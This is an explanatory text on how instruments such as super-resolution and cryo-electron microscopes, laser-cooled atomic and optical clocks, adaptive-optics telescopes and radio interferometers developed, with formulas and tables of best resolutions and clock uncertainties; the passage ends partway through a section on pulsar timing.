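The scanning tunnelling microscope does without a lens entirely. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built it at IBM's laboratory near Zurich in 1981. It holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre or so above a surface, close enough for electrons to cross the gap by quantum tunnelling. The current I depends on the gap d roughly as

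I ∝ e^(−2κd)

For a typical metal, κ is about 11 per nanometre, so widening the gap by 0.1 nm cuts the current about ninefold. As the tip scans, electronics move it up and down to keep the current constant, and these movements trace the surface atom by atom. The sample must conduct electricity, and the microscope images only the surface. Many experiments also need an ultrahigh vacuum to keep the surface clean.

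### Fluorescent molecules

The electron beam and vacuum in an electron microscope kill living cells, so many biologists continued to use fluorescence microscopes, in which dyes or proteins absorb light of one colour and emit another. Two methods get past Abbe's limit by controlling which of these molecules glow.

Stefan Hell proposed the first, stimulated emission depletion (STED), with Jan Wichmann in 1994 and demonstrated it in 2000. One laser excites the molecules in a small spot. A second beam, shaped like a ring, makes the excited molecules around the edge give up their energy before they can fluoresce. Only those in the dark centre of the ring still glow, and the microscope scans this small glowing area across the sample. Its width is

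d = λ / (2NA √(1 + I/I_s))

where I is the peak intensity of the second beam and I_s is the intensity that suppresses about half the fluorescence. If I is 100 times I_s, the 196 nm from the earlier example shrinks to about 20 nm. In theory the width can shrink indefinitely, but halving it takes about four times the intensity, and so much light can damage living tissue.

Both beams still obey Abbe's limit. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* makes this point about the limit in general. The improvement comes from how the molecules respond to strong light.

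The other method locates molecules one at a time. Light from a single molecule forms a blurred spot, but the centre of the spot can be found much more precisely than its width. If the spot has a standard deviation σ and the camera detects N photons, the uncertainty in the molecule's position is roughly

σ / √N

With σ = 100 nm, 100 photons give a precision of 10 nm and 10,000 photons give 1 nm. Background light and the camera's pixel size make the precision somewhat worse.

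Glowing molecules can be located from the centers of their blurred spots only if the spots don't overlap. But showing details of 20 nm takes a label about every 10 nm, so a square 200 nm across needs some 400 labels. In 1995, Eric Betzig suggested imaging a few labels at a time and combining the results, but he needed a good way to keep most of the labels dark.

### A jellyfish protein

The solution came from green fluorescent protein (GFP), first observed in the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* in 1962, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Glowing proteins* (2008). Osamu Shimomura had no idea his study of the jellyfish would transform biology, as *How the jellyfish's green light revolutionised bioscience* recounts, and about thirty years passed before Martin Chalfie used GFP to study cells. Biologists can attach the GFP gene to the gene for another protein, so that the cell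 makes that protein with a fluorescent label attached.

William Moerner detected a single molecule in a crystal at liquid-helium temperature in 1989. In 1997 he and Robert Dickson watched single molecules of a GFP variant at room temperature and, to their surprise, saw them blink. The molecules eventually went dark, but violet light switched them back on. In 2002 George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz made a version of GFP that stayed dark until violet light activated it.

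Betzig had left research to work for his father's machine-tool company. According to Nokia, which now owns his former employer Bell Labs, progress in fluorescent proteins while he was away gave him a new way to pursue his idea. In *Imaging intracellular fluorescent proteins at nanometer resolution* (2006), Betzig, Patterson and colleagues activated a few molecules at a time, located each to within 2 to 25 nm, bleached them permanently and repeated the process. They then combined all the positions into an image of the whole structure.

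Shimomura discovered GFP by purifying chemicals from jellyfish, not by using a microscope. The later discovery that light could switch GFP back on is a better example of microscopes improving through the science they make possible, because it required a microscope that could see single molecules. Nine years after that discovery, switching was an essential part of a microscope with much better resolution.

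In 2016 Hell's group combined the two approaches in MINFLUX, which uses the dark centre of a ring-shaped beam to search for a single molecule. It can locate a molecule to within about a nanometre using far fewer photons. The fluorescent label GFP is about 4 nm long, so at this precision the label's size also matters.

### Cryo-electron microscopy

Proteins in an ordinary electron microscope dry out in the vacuum, and the beam soon destroys them. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group developed a way to freeze proteins by plunging a thin film of water containing them into a very cold liquid, now usually ethane. The water freezes too fast to form crystals, which would interfere with the beam, and the glassy ice holds the proteins in their natural shape. Henderson and Hasnain (2026), in *CryoEM in the fast lane of structural biology*, count this method among the field's fundamental breakthroughs.

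Freezing slows the damage but does not stop it, so microscopists use few electrons and get very noisy images. Software finds thousands of copies of the same molecule, works out which way each one is facing, and combines them into a three-dimensional map. Averaging N images reduces the random noise by a factor of about √N.

Direct electron detectors made electron microscope images much better from about 2012. Earlier digital cameras turned electrons into light before recording them, which blurred the signal. The new detectors register electrons directly in a silicon chip, using technology that grew out of sensors physicists had developed to track particles in collider experiments. Accelerators and electron microscopes had both developed from vacuum tubes, so the technology passed between two related kinds of instrument. The detectors are also fast enough to record a film, so software can correct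 for the sample's movement under the beam.

In 2014, a cryo-electron microscope map of part of a ribosome, the cell's protein factory, had a resolution of 0.32 nm, which was impressive enough to signal a "resolution revolution". Researchers now reach that resolution daily, according to *The resolution revolution revisited* (Egelman, 2026). Cryo-electron microscopy has also overtaken X-ray crystallography for cell membrane proteins, which are hard to crystallise. Henderson and Hasnain count 8,386 structures of these proteins from cryo-electron microscopy and 6,170 from X-ray crystallography.

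The record resolution of 0.109 nm comes from apoferritin, an unusually stable protein whose 24 identical parts provide 24 copies to average in each image. *Atomic resolution cryo-EM at 200 keV* (Danev, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a resolution of 0.124 nm on a relatively cheap microscope, using about 615,000 images of apoferritin, or nearly 15 million copies of the repeating part. Resolution is worse for more typical proteins. *Comparative assessment of crystallographic and cryo‐EM models in the Protein Data Bank* (Wlodawer, Rubach and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.33 nm for cryo-electron microscopy and 0.20 nm for X-ray crystallography.

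Danev and colleagues also used their images to discover that the tilt of the microscope's beam had been drifting. Accounting for the drift by analysing each hour's data separately improved the resolution from 0.156 to 0.135 nm. Software can correct some lens errors in a similar way, which helps explain why aberration correctors have mattered less here than in materials science. Of the two teams that first reached atomic resolution in 2020, only one used a corrector.

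### The best resolutions by method

The figures below are not strictly comparable. Ptychographers measure the gap between two atoms, while MINFLUX users measure the uncertainty in one molecule's position. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers make two maps, each from half the images, and find the smallest detail on which the maps agree.

| Method | Best figure | Can image | Cannot image |
|---|---|---|---|
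| Ordinary light microscope | about 200 nm | living cells | the structure of single proteins |
| MINFLUX | about 1 nm | labelled molecules in cells | anything without a label |
| Aberration-corrected electron microscope | about 0.05 nm (2009) | thin, sturdy materials | living cells |
| Electron ptychography | 0.0147 nm (2025) | individual atoms in very thin crystals | living cells or thick samples |
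| Cryo-electron microscopy | 0.109 nm (2024), 0.124 nm (2026) | many frozen copies of a large molecule | most small proteins |
| Scanning tunnelling microscope | about 0.1 nm | conducting surfaces | insulators or anything below the surface |

Small proteins are difficult to image with cryo-electron microscopy because software cannot easily tell which way they are facing. Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, report that proteins under 50 kilodaltons, lighter than a single haemoglobin molecule, make up less than 2 per cent of deposited maps. One possible remedy is a focused laser beam that slows the electrons slightly and increases the contrast. Another is to cool samples from 80 K to nearly the temperature of liquid helium, but so far this has slowed structural damage by a factor of only about 1.5.

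## Lasers, laser cooling and atomic clocks

Lasers made Hell's microscopes possible and have improved clocks by an even larger factor. Physicists who wanted better clocks learned to slow atoms with laser light. In 1988 one group found atoms far colder than the theoretical minimum, and the explanation led to still colder atoms and a new generation of clocks.

### How an atomic clock works

An atom can move from one energy level to another by absorbing radiation of the right frequency. For the two levels used in caesium clocks, that frequency is 9,192,631,770 cycles a second, in the microwave range. An oscillator, often a quartz crystal, generates microwaves near this frequency, and a detector measures how many atoms change level. If the oscillator drifts, fewer atoms change level, and electronics correct its frequency. The atoms serve as the reference because all caesium atoms are the same,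 while quartz crystals age and differ from one another.

Atoms respond to a narrow range of frequencies, called a line. Most clocks expose the atoms to two pulses of radiation a time T apart, which makes the line about 1/2T wide. A narrower line lets the clock find the centre more precisely. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives the fraction by which a clock's frequency still varies after averaging for a time τ as roughly

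σ ≈ (1/Q) √(T_c / Nτ)

Here Q is the frequency divided by the width of the line, N is the number of atoms and T_c is the time one measurement takes. N matters because each atom ends up in one level or the other at random, so the count fluctuates like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

Averaging does not remove constant errors, such as a shift from a stray magnetic field. Physicists estimate these separately, and the total is the clock's systematic uncertainty.

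### From stimulated emission to the laser

In 1917 Albert Einstein considered atoms with two energy levels in equilibrium with radiation of frequency ν. N₁ atoms are in the lower level and N₂ in the upper, and ρ is the intensity of the radiation. Atoms absorb radiation at a rate BρN₁ and emit it spontaneously at a rate AN₂, where A and B are constants. Einstein added a third process, stimulated emission, in which radiation makes an excited atom emit more of the same radiation. In equilibrium,

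BρN₁ = AN₂ + BρN₂

The theory of heat gives N₁/N₂ = e^(hν/kT), so

ρ = (A/B) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

This has the form of Planck's law, which describes the measured spectrum of hot objects. Without stimulated emission the −1 would disappear, and the formula would fail at low frequencies.

In ordinary matter more atoms are in the lower energy level than the upper one, so absorption exceeds stimulated emission. Amplifying radiation requires more atoms in the upper level. In 1954 Charles Townes's group at Columbia University achieved this with ammonia in a device called the maser. They used electric fields to separate the excited molecules and send them into a metal cavity, where they emitted microwaves. Townes had worked on wartime radar, then used microwaves to study molecules, and wanted a source of shorter wavelengths for that research. In 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first laser, which amplifies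 light instead of microwaves.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Advanced information* (1997), Einstein showed in 1917 that atoms recoil when they absorb or emit light. Experimenters could make little use of this until they had lasers, especially the dye laser of 1966, which they could tune to an atom's resonant frequency.

### Cooling atoms with light

Atoms in a gas at room temperature move at about 300 metres a second and cross a metre-long apparatus in about 3 milliseconds, which keeps the measurement time T short. Ordinary refrigeration helps only a little. Phillips points out in his 1997 Nobel lecture, *Laser cooling and trapping of neutral atoms*, that helium atoms at 4 K still move at 90 metres a second, and almost any other gas would have condensed at that temperature.

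In 1975 Theodor Hänsch and Arthur Schawlow, and separately David Wineland and Hans Dehmelt, proposed using lasers to cool atoms. Two beams hit the atoms from opposite sides, at a frequency slightly below the one the atoms absorb best. The Doppler effect raises the apparent frequency of the beam that an atom is moving towards, so the atom absorbs more photons from that beam and slows down. It then emits photons in random directions, so the recoils average out. Each photon absorbed slows a sodium atom by about 3 centimetres a second, so stopping an atom moving at 1,000 metres a second takes some 30,000 photons.

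The random kicks also heat the atoms a little. Cooling weakens as the atoms slow down, while this heating continues at the same rate. The two balance at the Doppler limit,

k_B T = ħΓ/2

where T is now the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and Γ is the rate at which excited atoms emit light. For sodium the limit is 240 microkelvin (µK), or 240 millionths of a degree above absolute zero.

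In 1985 Steven Chu's group at Bell Laboratories cooled sodium atoms with three pairs of laser beams, an arrangement known as optical molasses because the atoms move as if through syrup. To measure the temperature, the group switched the beams off, let the atoms drift, and switched the beams on again to see how many were left. The result was 240 µK, with an uncertainty range of 180 to 440 µK, which agreed with the theory.

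### Colder than the limit

William Phillips's group at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, found the first discrepancy in 1987. Atoms stayed in the molasses longest when the lasers were tuned more than three linewidths below the atoms' frequency, whereas theory predicted less than one linewidth. Paul Lett, a member of the group, argued for measuring the temperature again.

The group switched off the molasses and waited for atoms to reach a probe beam, which would make them glow. They had put the probe above the molasses for convenience, and saw nothing. They spent days testing the detector, and even heated some atoms to check that it could detect them. When they moved the probe below the molasses, a strong signal appeared at once. The atoms were at about 40 µK and had been too slow to climb to the probe.

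At 240 µK a sodium atom's typical vertical speed is 30 centimetres a second, enough to rise 4.6 millimetres (v²/2g). The probe was about a centimetre from the centre of a cloud 4.5 millimetres in radius, so many atoms should have reached it at that temperature. At 40 µK the typical atom rises less than a millimetre.

Phillips's group trusted the result only after three other methods also gave temperatures well below the limit. Chu's group, by then at Stanford, and Claude Cohen-Tannoudji's in Paris soon confirmed it. The earlier Bell Labs reading had agreed with the theory by coincidence. In *Observation of Atoms Laser-Cooled Below the Doppler Limit*, Rolston attributes that reading to a stray magnetic field from an ion pump, a type of vacuum pump developed from discharge tubes.

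### A new theory of cooling

The Doppler limit is correct for an atom with only two energy levels. But in sodium each level has several sublevels, which physicists had assumed did not matter. Jean Dalibard and Cohen-Tannoudji worked out why the sublevels do matter.

Where opposing laser beams overlap, the light's polarisation changes over less than a wavelength. The light shifts each sublevel's energy by different amounts in different places, so a moving atom meets a series of energy hills and loses speed as it climbs. Near the top, the light tends to transfer the atom to another sublevel, which is at the bottom of a hill there, and the atom has to climb again. The emitted light carries away the energy. Physicists call this Sisyphus cooling, after the man in Greek myth who had to push a stone uphill forever.

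The theory also explained why changing the magnetic field by 0.2 millitesla had raised the temperature from 40 to 120 µK, even though such a weak field should hardly have affected Doppler cooling. If the theory was right, brighter light would make the atoms less sensitive to the field. Phillips phoned his laboratory from a conference in Paris in 1988 to ask for the measurement, which confirmed the prediction.

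In the new theory, atoms get colder, up to a point, as experimenters dim the lasers or tune them further from the atoms' frequency. By 1989 the Paris group and Phillips had cooled caesium to 2.5 µK, about a thousand times colder than a dilution refrigerator can make a solid, though only as a very thin gas. The next limit is the recoil from a single photon, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts at 0.2 µK for caesium. Cohen-Tannoudji's group cooled helium below its equivalent limit by making nearly motionless atoms stop absorbing light.

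### Fountain clocks

In the 1950s Jerrold Zacharias of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to lengthen T by throwing caesium atoms upwards, so that they would pass through the microwaves on the way up and again on the way down, but too few slow atoms came back.

Laser cooling solved this, but Doppler cooling alone would barely have been adequate. An atom that rises one metre returns after 0.9 seconds. In that time a caesium cloud at its Doppler limit of about 125 µK spreads by roughly 8 centimetres in each direction, so most of it misses the opening, which is about a centimetre wide. At 2 µK the cloud spreads by one centimetre.

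Paris physicists had a fountain clock running by the mid-1990s, and NIST's first, NIST-F1, started in 1999. Rolston says the observation time increased a hundredfold. In 1997 the Academy put the precision of the best clocks at one part in 10¹⁴ and reported a prediction that fountains would improve it by a factor of 100. *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best caesium clocks at 1 to 2 parts in 10¹⁶, close to the predicted improvement.

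This is a strong example of an instrument loop, with a cycle time of seven to eleven years. Phillips had wanted better clocks from the start, but found the extra cooling while trying to understand how the optical molasses worked. He considered the extra cooling essential to fountain clocks.

### Optical clocks and frequency combs

The other way to increase Q is to use a higher frequency. A strontium ion absorbs light at about 445 trillion cycles a second, 48,000 times the caesium frequency. Some optical clocks use a single ion in an electric trap. Others hold thousands of neutral atoms in an optical lattice, a pattern of bright and dark bands made by crossing laser beams.

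Lattices also came partly from the molasses experiments. In 1990 Phillips's group analysed the light from atoms in molasses and found an unexpected narrow peak. It was narrow because the atoms were trapped in the valleys between the energy hills, and confining them to less than a wavelength removed the Doppler broadening. A lattice shifts the two energy levels whose difference a clock measures, but in 2001 Hidetoshi Katori of the University of Tokyo proposed choosing a wavelength for the lattice light that shifts both by the same amount.

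According to the stability formula, a single-ion clock needs about two months of averaging to reach one part in 10¹⁸, while a lattice clock with 10,000 atoms needs under nine minutes. Both figures assume a line one cycle per second wide and one-second measurements. Real clocks are slower, largely because of noise in the laser. *Improved systematic evaluation of a strontium optical clock with uncertainty below 1×10⁻¹⁸* (2025) reports that a lattice clock in Hefei, China, took about eight hours.

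No electronic counter can follow light's oscillations directly. Before 2000, a few laboratories linked light to microwaves through a chain of lasers and oscillators that could fill a room. A frequency comb replaced the chain with one laser that emits very short pulses at a steady rate f_r. Its light consists of many evenly spaced frequencies,

f_n = n f_r + f₀

where n is a whole number. The pulse rate is easy to count, but the offset f₀ is harder to find. If the comb covers a factor of two in frequency, physicists can double line n and compare it with line 2n:

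2(n f_r + f₀) − (2n f_r + f₀) = f₀

Physicists then find the clock laser's frequency from the small difference between it and the nearest line of the frequency comb. At a billion pulses a second, the line nearest the strontium ion's frequency is about number 445,000. Hänsch and John Hall, two pioneers of laser cooling, shared the 2005 Nobel Prize partly for this work. The special glass fibre that spread the pulses over a wide enough range of colours came from outside the field.

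| Clock | Year | Fractional uncertainty | Equivalent to one second in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caesium clock | 1955 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 300 years |
| Best clocks before fountains took over | 1997 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 million years |
| Caesium fountains | 2026 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 300 million years |
| Ytterbium ion | 2016 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 11 billion years |
| Strontium lattice | 2024 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 40 billion years |
| Aluminium ion | 2025 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 58 billion years |
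| Calcium ion | 2026 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 72 billion years |

The optical figures for 2016 and 2024 are from *Improved systematic uncertainty evaluation of the ¹⁷¹Yb optical lattice clock NMIJ-Yb1* (2026), and the later ones from *Inverse identification of thermal-radiative parameters for reduced effective-temperature uncertainty* (2026).

Heat radiation from the clock's own walls is now one of the largest sources of error. Its intensity rises with the fourth power of temperature, so walls at 77 K emit about 230 times less than walls at 300 K. The builders of the calcium clock therefore cooled it with liquid nitrogen.

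### Clocks that measure height

In general relativity, a clock runs faster the higher it is. Near the ground, a difference in height H changes its frequency by

Δν/ν = gH/c²

which is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per metre. Caesium fountains can barely detect a metre. In 2010 NIST physicists raised an aluminium-ion clock by 33 centimetres and measured the change, and the calcium clock's uncertainty corresponds to a height of 4 millimetres. Clocks this good could help surveyors map height and gravity.

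The same effect complicates timekeeping. A clock in Boulder, Colorado, at about 1,650 metres, runs faster than one at sea level by 1.8 × 10⁻¹³, which is about a thousand times the uncertainty of a caesium fountain. Physicists correct for this, but a one-centimetre error in height now matters. If two distant clocks disagree by 10⁻¹⁸, either a clock or the height survey could be wrong. Physicists can check by carrying a portable clock from one site to the other.

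### Squeezed light in gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space as they pass. The American detector LIGO detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two 4-kilometre arms and comparing them when they return. The first wave it detected, in 2015, changed the difference between the arms' lengths by roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres at its peak, about 1/400 of the width of a proton.

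At higher frequencies, the main limit is quantum noise. Even empty space contains a fluctuating electromagnetic field. In 1981 the American physicist Carlton Caves showed that the noise comes from fluctuations entering through the side of the detector where no laser light goes in. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of the fluctuations in two properties of light, amplitude and phase:

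ΔX₁ ΔX₂ ≥ 1/4

The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of the fluctuations in light's phase and amplitude, but not for either one separately. Caves therefore proposed sending "squeezed" light into an interferometer, with smaller fluctuations in phase and larger ones in amplitude.

Bell Labs physicists first produced squeezed light in 1985, and LIGO adopted it for regular observations in 2019. It extended LIGO's range by 12 to 14 per cent, which raised the expected number of detections by about 40 per cent at one of its two sites and 50 per cent at the other, because the number of sources grows with the cube of the distance. Squeezing reduced fluctuations in the light's phase but increased those in its amplitude, which push the mirrors around and add noise at low frequencies. In 2023 LIGO added a 300-metre optical cavity that makes the squeezing reduce amplitude fluctuations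 at low frequencies and phase fluctuations at high ones.

The science that fed back into the detector was a quantum theory of its noise, and the cycle took 38 years. The detection of gravitational waves has contributed little to the design of better detectors, much as the discovery of the Higgs boson has done little to improve accelerators.

### Nuclear clocks

A clock could use an atom's nucleus instead of its electrons. The nucleus is much smaller, so stray fields should disturb it less. Most nuclear transitions need thousands or millions of electronvolts, far too much for a laser, but one in thorium-229 needs only 8.4. Ekkehard Peik and Christian Tamm of Germany's national metrology institute proposed a clock based on it in 2003, when physicists thought the energy was 3.5 electronvolts. At the true energy, the transition requires ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 148 nanometres. *A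 thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop* (2026) dates the first suitable continuous lasers to 2025.

The paper describes a clock at TU Wien in Vienna that uses thorium in a calcium fluoride crystal. The team measures how much laser light the thorium nuclei absorb, which gives a continuous signal for steering the laser. Relying on the light the nuclei emit would make the clock very slow, because an excited nucleus takes about ten minutes to decay. ChinaTechNews' *World's first nuclear clock is ready* (2026) reports that this team and one involving Tsinghua University in Beijing published papers on their clocks in *Nature* on the same day in October 2026.

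Nuclear clocks are still much less precise than optical ones. *A nuclear clock synchronized to ²²⁹Th* (2026) reports an instability of 5 × 10⁻¹³/√τ, with τ in seconds. At that rate, the clock would need three days of averaging to reach 10⁻¹⁵ and about 8,000 years to reach 10⁻¹⁸. Physicists are also interested in thorium because its frequency should be unusually sensitive to any change in the fundamental constants.

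### Redefining the second

Since 1967 the second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of caesium's microwave radiation. Optical clocks are now so much more accurate than caesium clocks that this definition limits how precisely their frequencies can be stated in cycles per second. *⁸⁸Sr⁺ optical clock with 7.9×10⁻¹⁹ systematic uncertainty* (Lindvall, Fordell and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-month comparison of a strontium-ion clock with international atomic time. The comparison gave the clock's frequency with a fractional uncertainty of 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, more than a hundred times the clock's own systematic uncertainty.

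Metrologists have not agreed on a replacement. They could choose a single optical transition or a weighted average of several, whose weights a committee could revise as clocks improve. According to minutes published in 2025 by the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, supporters of a single transition could not agree on which atom to use.

Optical clocks must also meet agreed tests before the second can be redefined. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (Senaviratne, 2026) lists the required uncertainty as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and the required agreement between independent comparisons of optical clocks as about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Optical clocks must contribute regularly to international atomic time as well. *Optical clocks steering TAI* (CoCoRICO, 2026) reports that a strontium clock in Paris did so for a year up to April 2026.

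Rapid progress is a reason to hesitate to redefine the second. *The unit of time* (2019) raised the possibility that a better atom might appear soon after the decision, and *Properties of a definition of the SI second* (2025) warns that a new definition could soon become obsolete. Metrologists still aim to decide in 2030, although users have no urgent need for the change, according to the BIPM minutes.

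## Telescopes

A telescope gathers light or other radiation from distant objects and shows finer or fainter detail than the eye can see. Discoveries made with telescopes have led to better telescopes less often than the equivalent has happened with clocks or accelerators, because facts about distant objects, such as what a planet is made of, rarely help anyone build a telescope. Most improvements came from optics, chemistry, electronics and military research. But astronomers have discovered a few kinds of object that they could use as parts of an instrument.

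### Lenses and mirrors

Galileo's telescope of 1609 had a convex lens at the front and a concave one at the eye. Using a magnification of about 20, he found four moons orbiting Jupiter in January 1610. In 1611 Johannes Kepler published a theory of lenses and a telescope design with two convex lenses. This design turned the image upside down but showed a wider area of sky. Galileo's discoveries gave Kepler a reason to write about telescopes, but his theory did not depend on those discoveries.

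Early lens telescopes blurred colours. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a single lens focuses them at different distances. Isaac Newton concluded from experiments with prisms that every material spreads colours in proportion to how much it bends light. If so, a second lens that cancelled the colour blur would also cancel the focusing. In 1668 Newton built a telescope with a curved mirror instead, since mirrors reflect all colours at the same angle.

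Newton was wrong about lenses. Flint glass, which contains lead, spreads colours more than ordinary crown glass does for the same amount of bending. Opticians describe this with a number V, which is lower for glass that spreads colours more. Two thin lenses in contact bring two colours to the same focus if

P₁/V₁ + P₂/V₂ = 0

where P is a lens's power, or 1 divided by its focal length. V is about 60 for crown glass and 36 for flint. A convex crown lens of power 2.5 and a concave flint lens of power −1.5 therefore cancel each other's colour blur and still have a combined power of 1. Chester Moore Hall, an English barrister, designed such a pair around 1730, and John Dollond patented the idea in 1758.

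Early mirrors were made of speculum metal, a copper–tin alloy that reflected only about two-thirds of the light. It also tarnished, and polishing it could spoil the mirror's shape. In the 1850s Carl von Steinheil and Léon Foucault used a chemical process to coat glass mirrors with silver, which reflects more than 90 per cent. Telescope owners could dissolve a tarnished coat and apply a new one without changing the shape of the glass. Like achromatic lenses, silvered mirrors came from the study of materials rather than from astronomy.

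### Adaptive optics

The smallest angle that a perfect telescope can resolve, in radians, is

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the main lens or mirror. For a 10-metre telescope, this gives 0.014 arcseconds in visible light of 550 nanometres and 0.055 arcseconds in infrared light of 2,200 nanometres. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

Even at a good site, turbulent air blurs stars to roughly 0.5 arcseconds, which is the finest detail a perfect 28-centimetre telescope could show in visible light. Without correction, a 10-metre telescope collects far more light than an amateur's but shows hardly any finer detail. Full correction in the infrared would make the detail about nine times finer.

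The American astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy in 1953, now known as adaptive optics. *Multiconjugate Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* (2020) credits Babcock's paper with essentially all the basic principles. A typical system works like this:

1. Light from the telescope reflects off a deformable mirror, which has many small pistons behind it.
2. A beam splitter sends some of the light to a wavefront sensor. In a common type, a grid of tiny lenses divides the light into patches and focuses each one to a spot. If the air has tilted the light in a patch, its spot moves sideways.
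3. A computer uses the positions of the spots to work out which mirror shape would cancel the distortion, and moves the pistons.
4. The rest of the light goes to the camera. The sensor comes after the deformable mirror, so it measures whatever error remains, and the cycle repeats about a thousand times a second.

The sensor needs a bright point of light near the target. According to SpaceNews' *Brings Astronomers Closer to Unveiling the Entire Sky with Adaptive Optics*, only about 1 per cent of the sky has a suitable star. Elsewhere, astronomers make an artificial one, called a laser guide star. *Integrated Laboratory Demonstrations of Multi-Object Adaptive Optics on a Simulated 10-Meter Telescope* (2009) describes tuning a laser to 589 nanometres, a wavelength that sodium atoms absorb and re-emit, and focusing it on a layer of sodium about 90 kilometres up. The sodium comes from meteors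 that burn up in the atmosphere.

Light from a laser guide star spreads out from a point 90 kilometres away, so it misses some of the turbulence that light from a real star passes through. The laser beam also wanders on its way up, so the sensor cannot measure how far the whole image has shifted. Observers still need a natural star to measure that shift, although a much fainter one will do.

An astronomer did discover the atmospheric sodium used to make guide stars. In 1929 Vesto Slipher of Lowell Observatory in Arizona recorded its yellow light in the spectrum of the night sky, more than fifty years before the first sodium guide star.

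### Secret military research

The US military built the first adaptive optics systems in the 1970s to track satellites and develop laser weapons, according to *On the influence of the Illuminati in astronomical adaptive optics* (2012). Astronomers had no access to this work and built their own first systems in the late 1980s.

The laser guide star also had two separate origins. *Laser guide star adaptive optics present and future* reports that the physicist William Happer proposed it in a classified paper in 1982, and that Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie proposed it openly in 1985. The US Air Force tested guide stars in New Mexico during the 1980s. Claire Max, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, pushed for declassification, according to an interview on Web of Stories. Duffner's *Revolutionary Imaging* describes how Robert Fugate, who led the Air Force work, announced the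 results to astronomers in Seattle in May 1991.

Secrecy probably delayed the equipment more than the idea. Foy and Labeyrie had the idea only three years after Happer, but the Multiple Mirror Telescope in Arizona, one of the first astronomical telescopes to use a laser guide star, did so in 1995, four years after the announcement. Even Livermore did not build its guide star from scratch. *Development of laser guide stars and adaptive optics for large astronomical telescopes* explains that the lasers came from a programme for separating isotopes.

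### Combining radio telescopes

Radio waves are so long that even a huge dish has poor resolution. At a wavelength of 21 centimetres, a 100-metre dish resolves about 530 arcseconds, more than a quarter of the Moon's width. Astronomers resolve finer detail by combining signals from separate dishes, a method called interferometry. Two dishes a distance B apart can distinguish details of about λ/B radians, where λ is the wavelength.

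Each pair of dishes measures how strongly the sky's radio brightness contains one pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. Adding up enough of these patterns produces an image. The Earth's rotation turns each pair relative to the sky, so the pair measures many patterns in a day. The Very Large Array (VLA) in New Mexico has 27 dishes, or 351 pairs.

*The History of Innovation in Radio Astronomy* (Ekers, 2012) traces the method to groups in Sydney and Cambridge that used wartime radar technology. The Sydney group had made an image of the Sun using the Earth's rotation by 1955, but the calculation took months by hand. In 1961 the Cambridge group used an early computer and programs that X-ray crystallographers in the same laboratory had written. Radio astronomers put the method together themselves, using equipment and mathematics from other fields.

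In 1967 astronomers began combining signals from radio telescopes too far apart to connect by cable. Each station recorded its signal on magnetic tape, along with the time from an atomic clock, and a computer combined the recordings later. At a wavelength of 4 centimetres, dishes 10,000 kilometres apart can resolve details about 0.0008 arcseconds across.

### Quasars as fixed points

To use such widely spaced dishes, astronomers must know exactly where they are. A radio wave reaches one dish later than the other by

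τ = B cos θ / c

where θ is the angle between the source and the line joining the dishes, and c is the speed of light. An error of one centimetre in B can change the delay by 33 trillionths of a second.

Quasars, which radio astronomers helped discover, made it possible to measure these distances. In 1963 Cyril Hazard used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to find the precise position of a radio source called 3C 273 by watching the Moon pass in front of it. The source matched what looked like a star, but Maarten Schmidt found from its spectrum that it was receding at about 15 per cent of the speed of light. It was therefore very distant and as bright as a whole galaxy. Astronomers now think quasars get their energy from matter falling into giant black holes.

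Quasars are bright, compact and so far away that they hardly seem to move. A quasar a billion light-years away, moving sideways at 1,000 kilometres a second, would shift by less than a millionth of an arcsecond a year. By measuring the delays between dishes for many quasars, astronomers can work out the quasars' directions and the dishes' positions together. They also observe a quasar near a faint target every few minutes to correct for the atmosphere, much as optical astronomers use a guide star.

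Radio telescopes helped astronomers identify quasars in 1963, which they now use to calibrate these telescopes. By about 1968, interferometers with antennas on separate continents were observing quasars. In 1998, astronomers adopted distant radio sources, mostly quasars, as the official reference points for positions in the sky.

### Pulsars as a gravitational-wave detector

Jocelyn Bell and Antony Hewish discovered pulsars with a Cambridge radio telescope in 1967. A pulsar is a small, dense, spinning star whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth like a lighthouse's. The steadiest ones spin at least 30 times a second. Liu and Chen report in *Pulsar Timing Array in the past decade* (2026) that astronomers can time the pulses from these stars to within tens of billionths of a second over decades.

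Pulsars are useful for detecting gravitational waves that take years to complete one cycle, far too slow for LIGO. Pairs of giant black holes in merging galaxies should produce a background of such waves. A wave that stretches space by a fraction h at frequency f shifts the pulses' arrival times by roughly h/2πf. Astronomers now estimate that h is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at one cycle a year, which gives a shift of about ten billionths of a second. Slower waves cause larger shifts, so long records help.

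Other things shift the pulses too. An error in the clocks on Earth makes every pulsar seem early or late together, and an error in the Earth's assumed position affects opposite sides of the sky in opposite ways. In 1983 Ronald Hellings and George Downs calculated the pattern that gravitational waves should produce. For two pulsars separated by an angle ζ, the expected correlation between their shifts is

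Γ = 1/2 − x/4 + (3/2) x ln x, where x = (1 − cos ζ)/2

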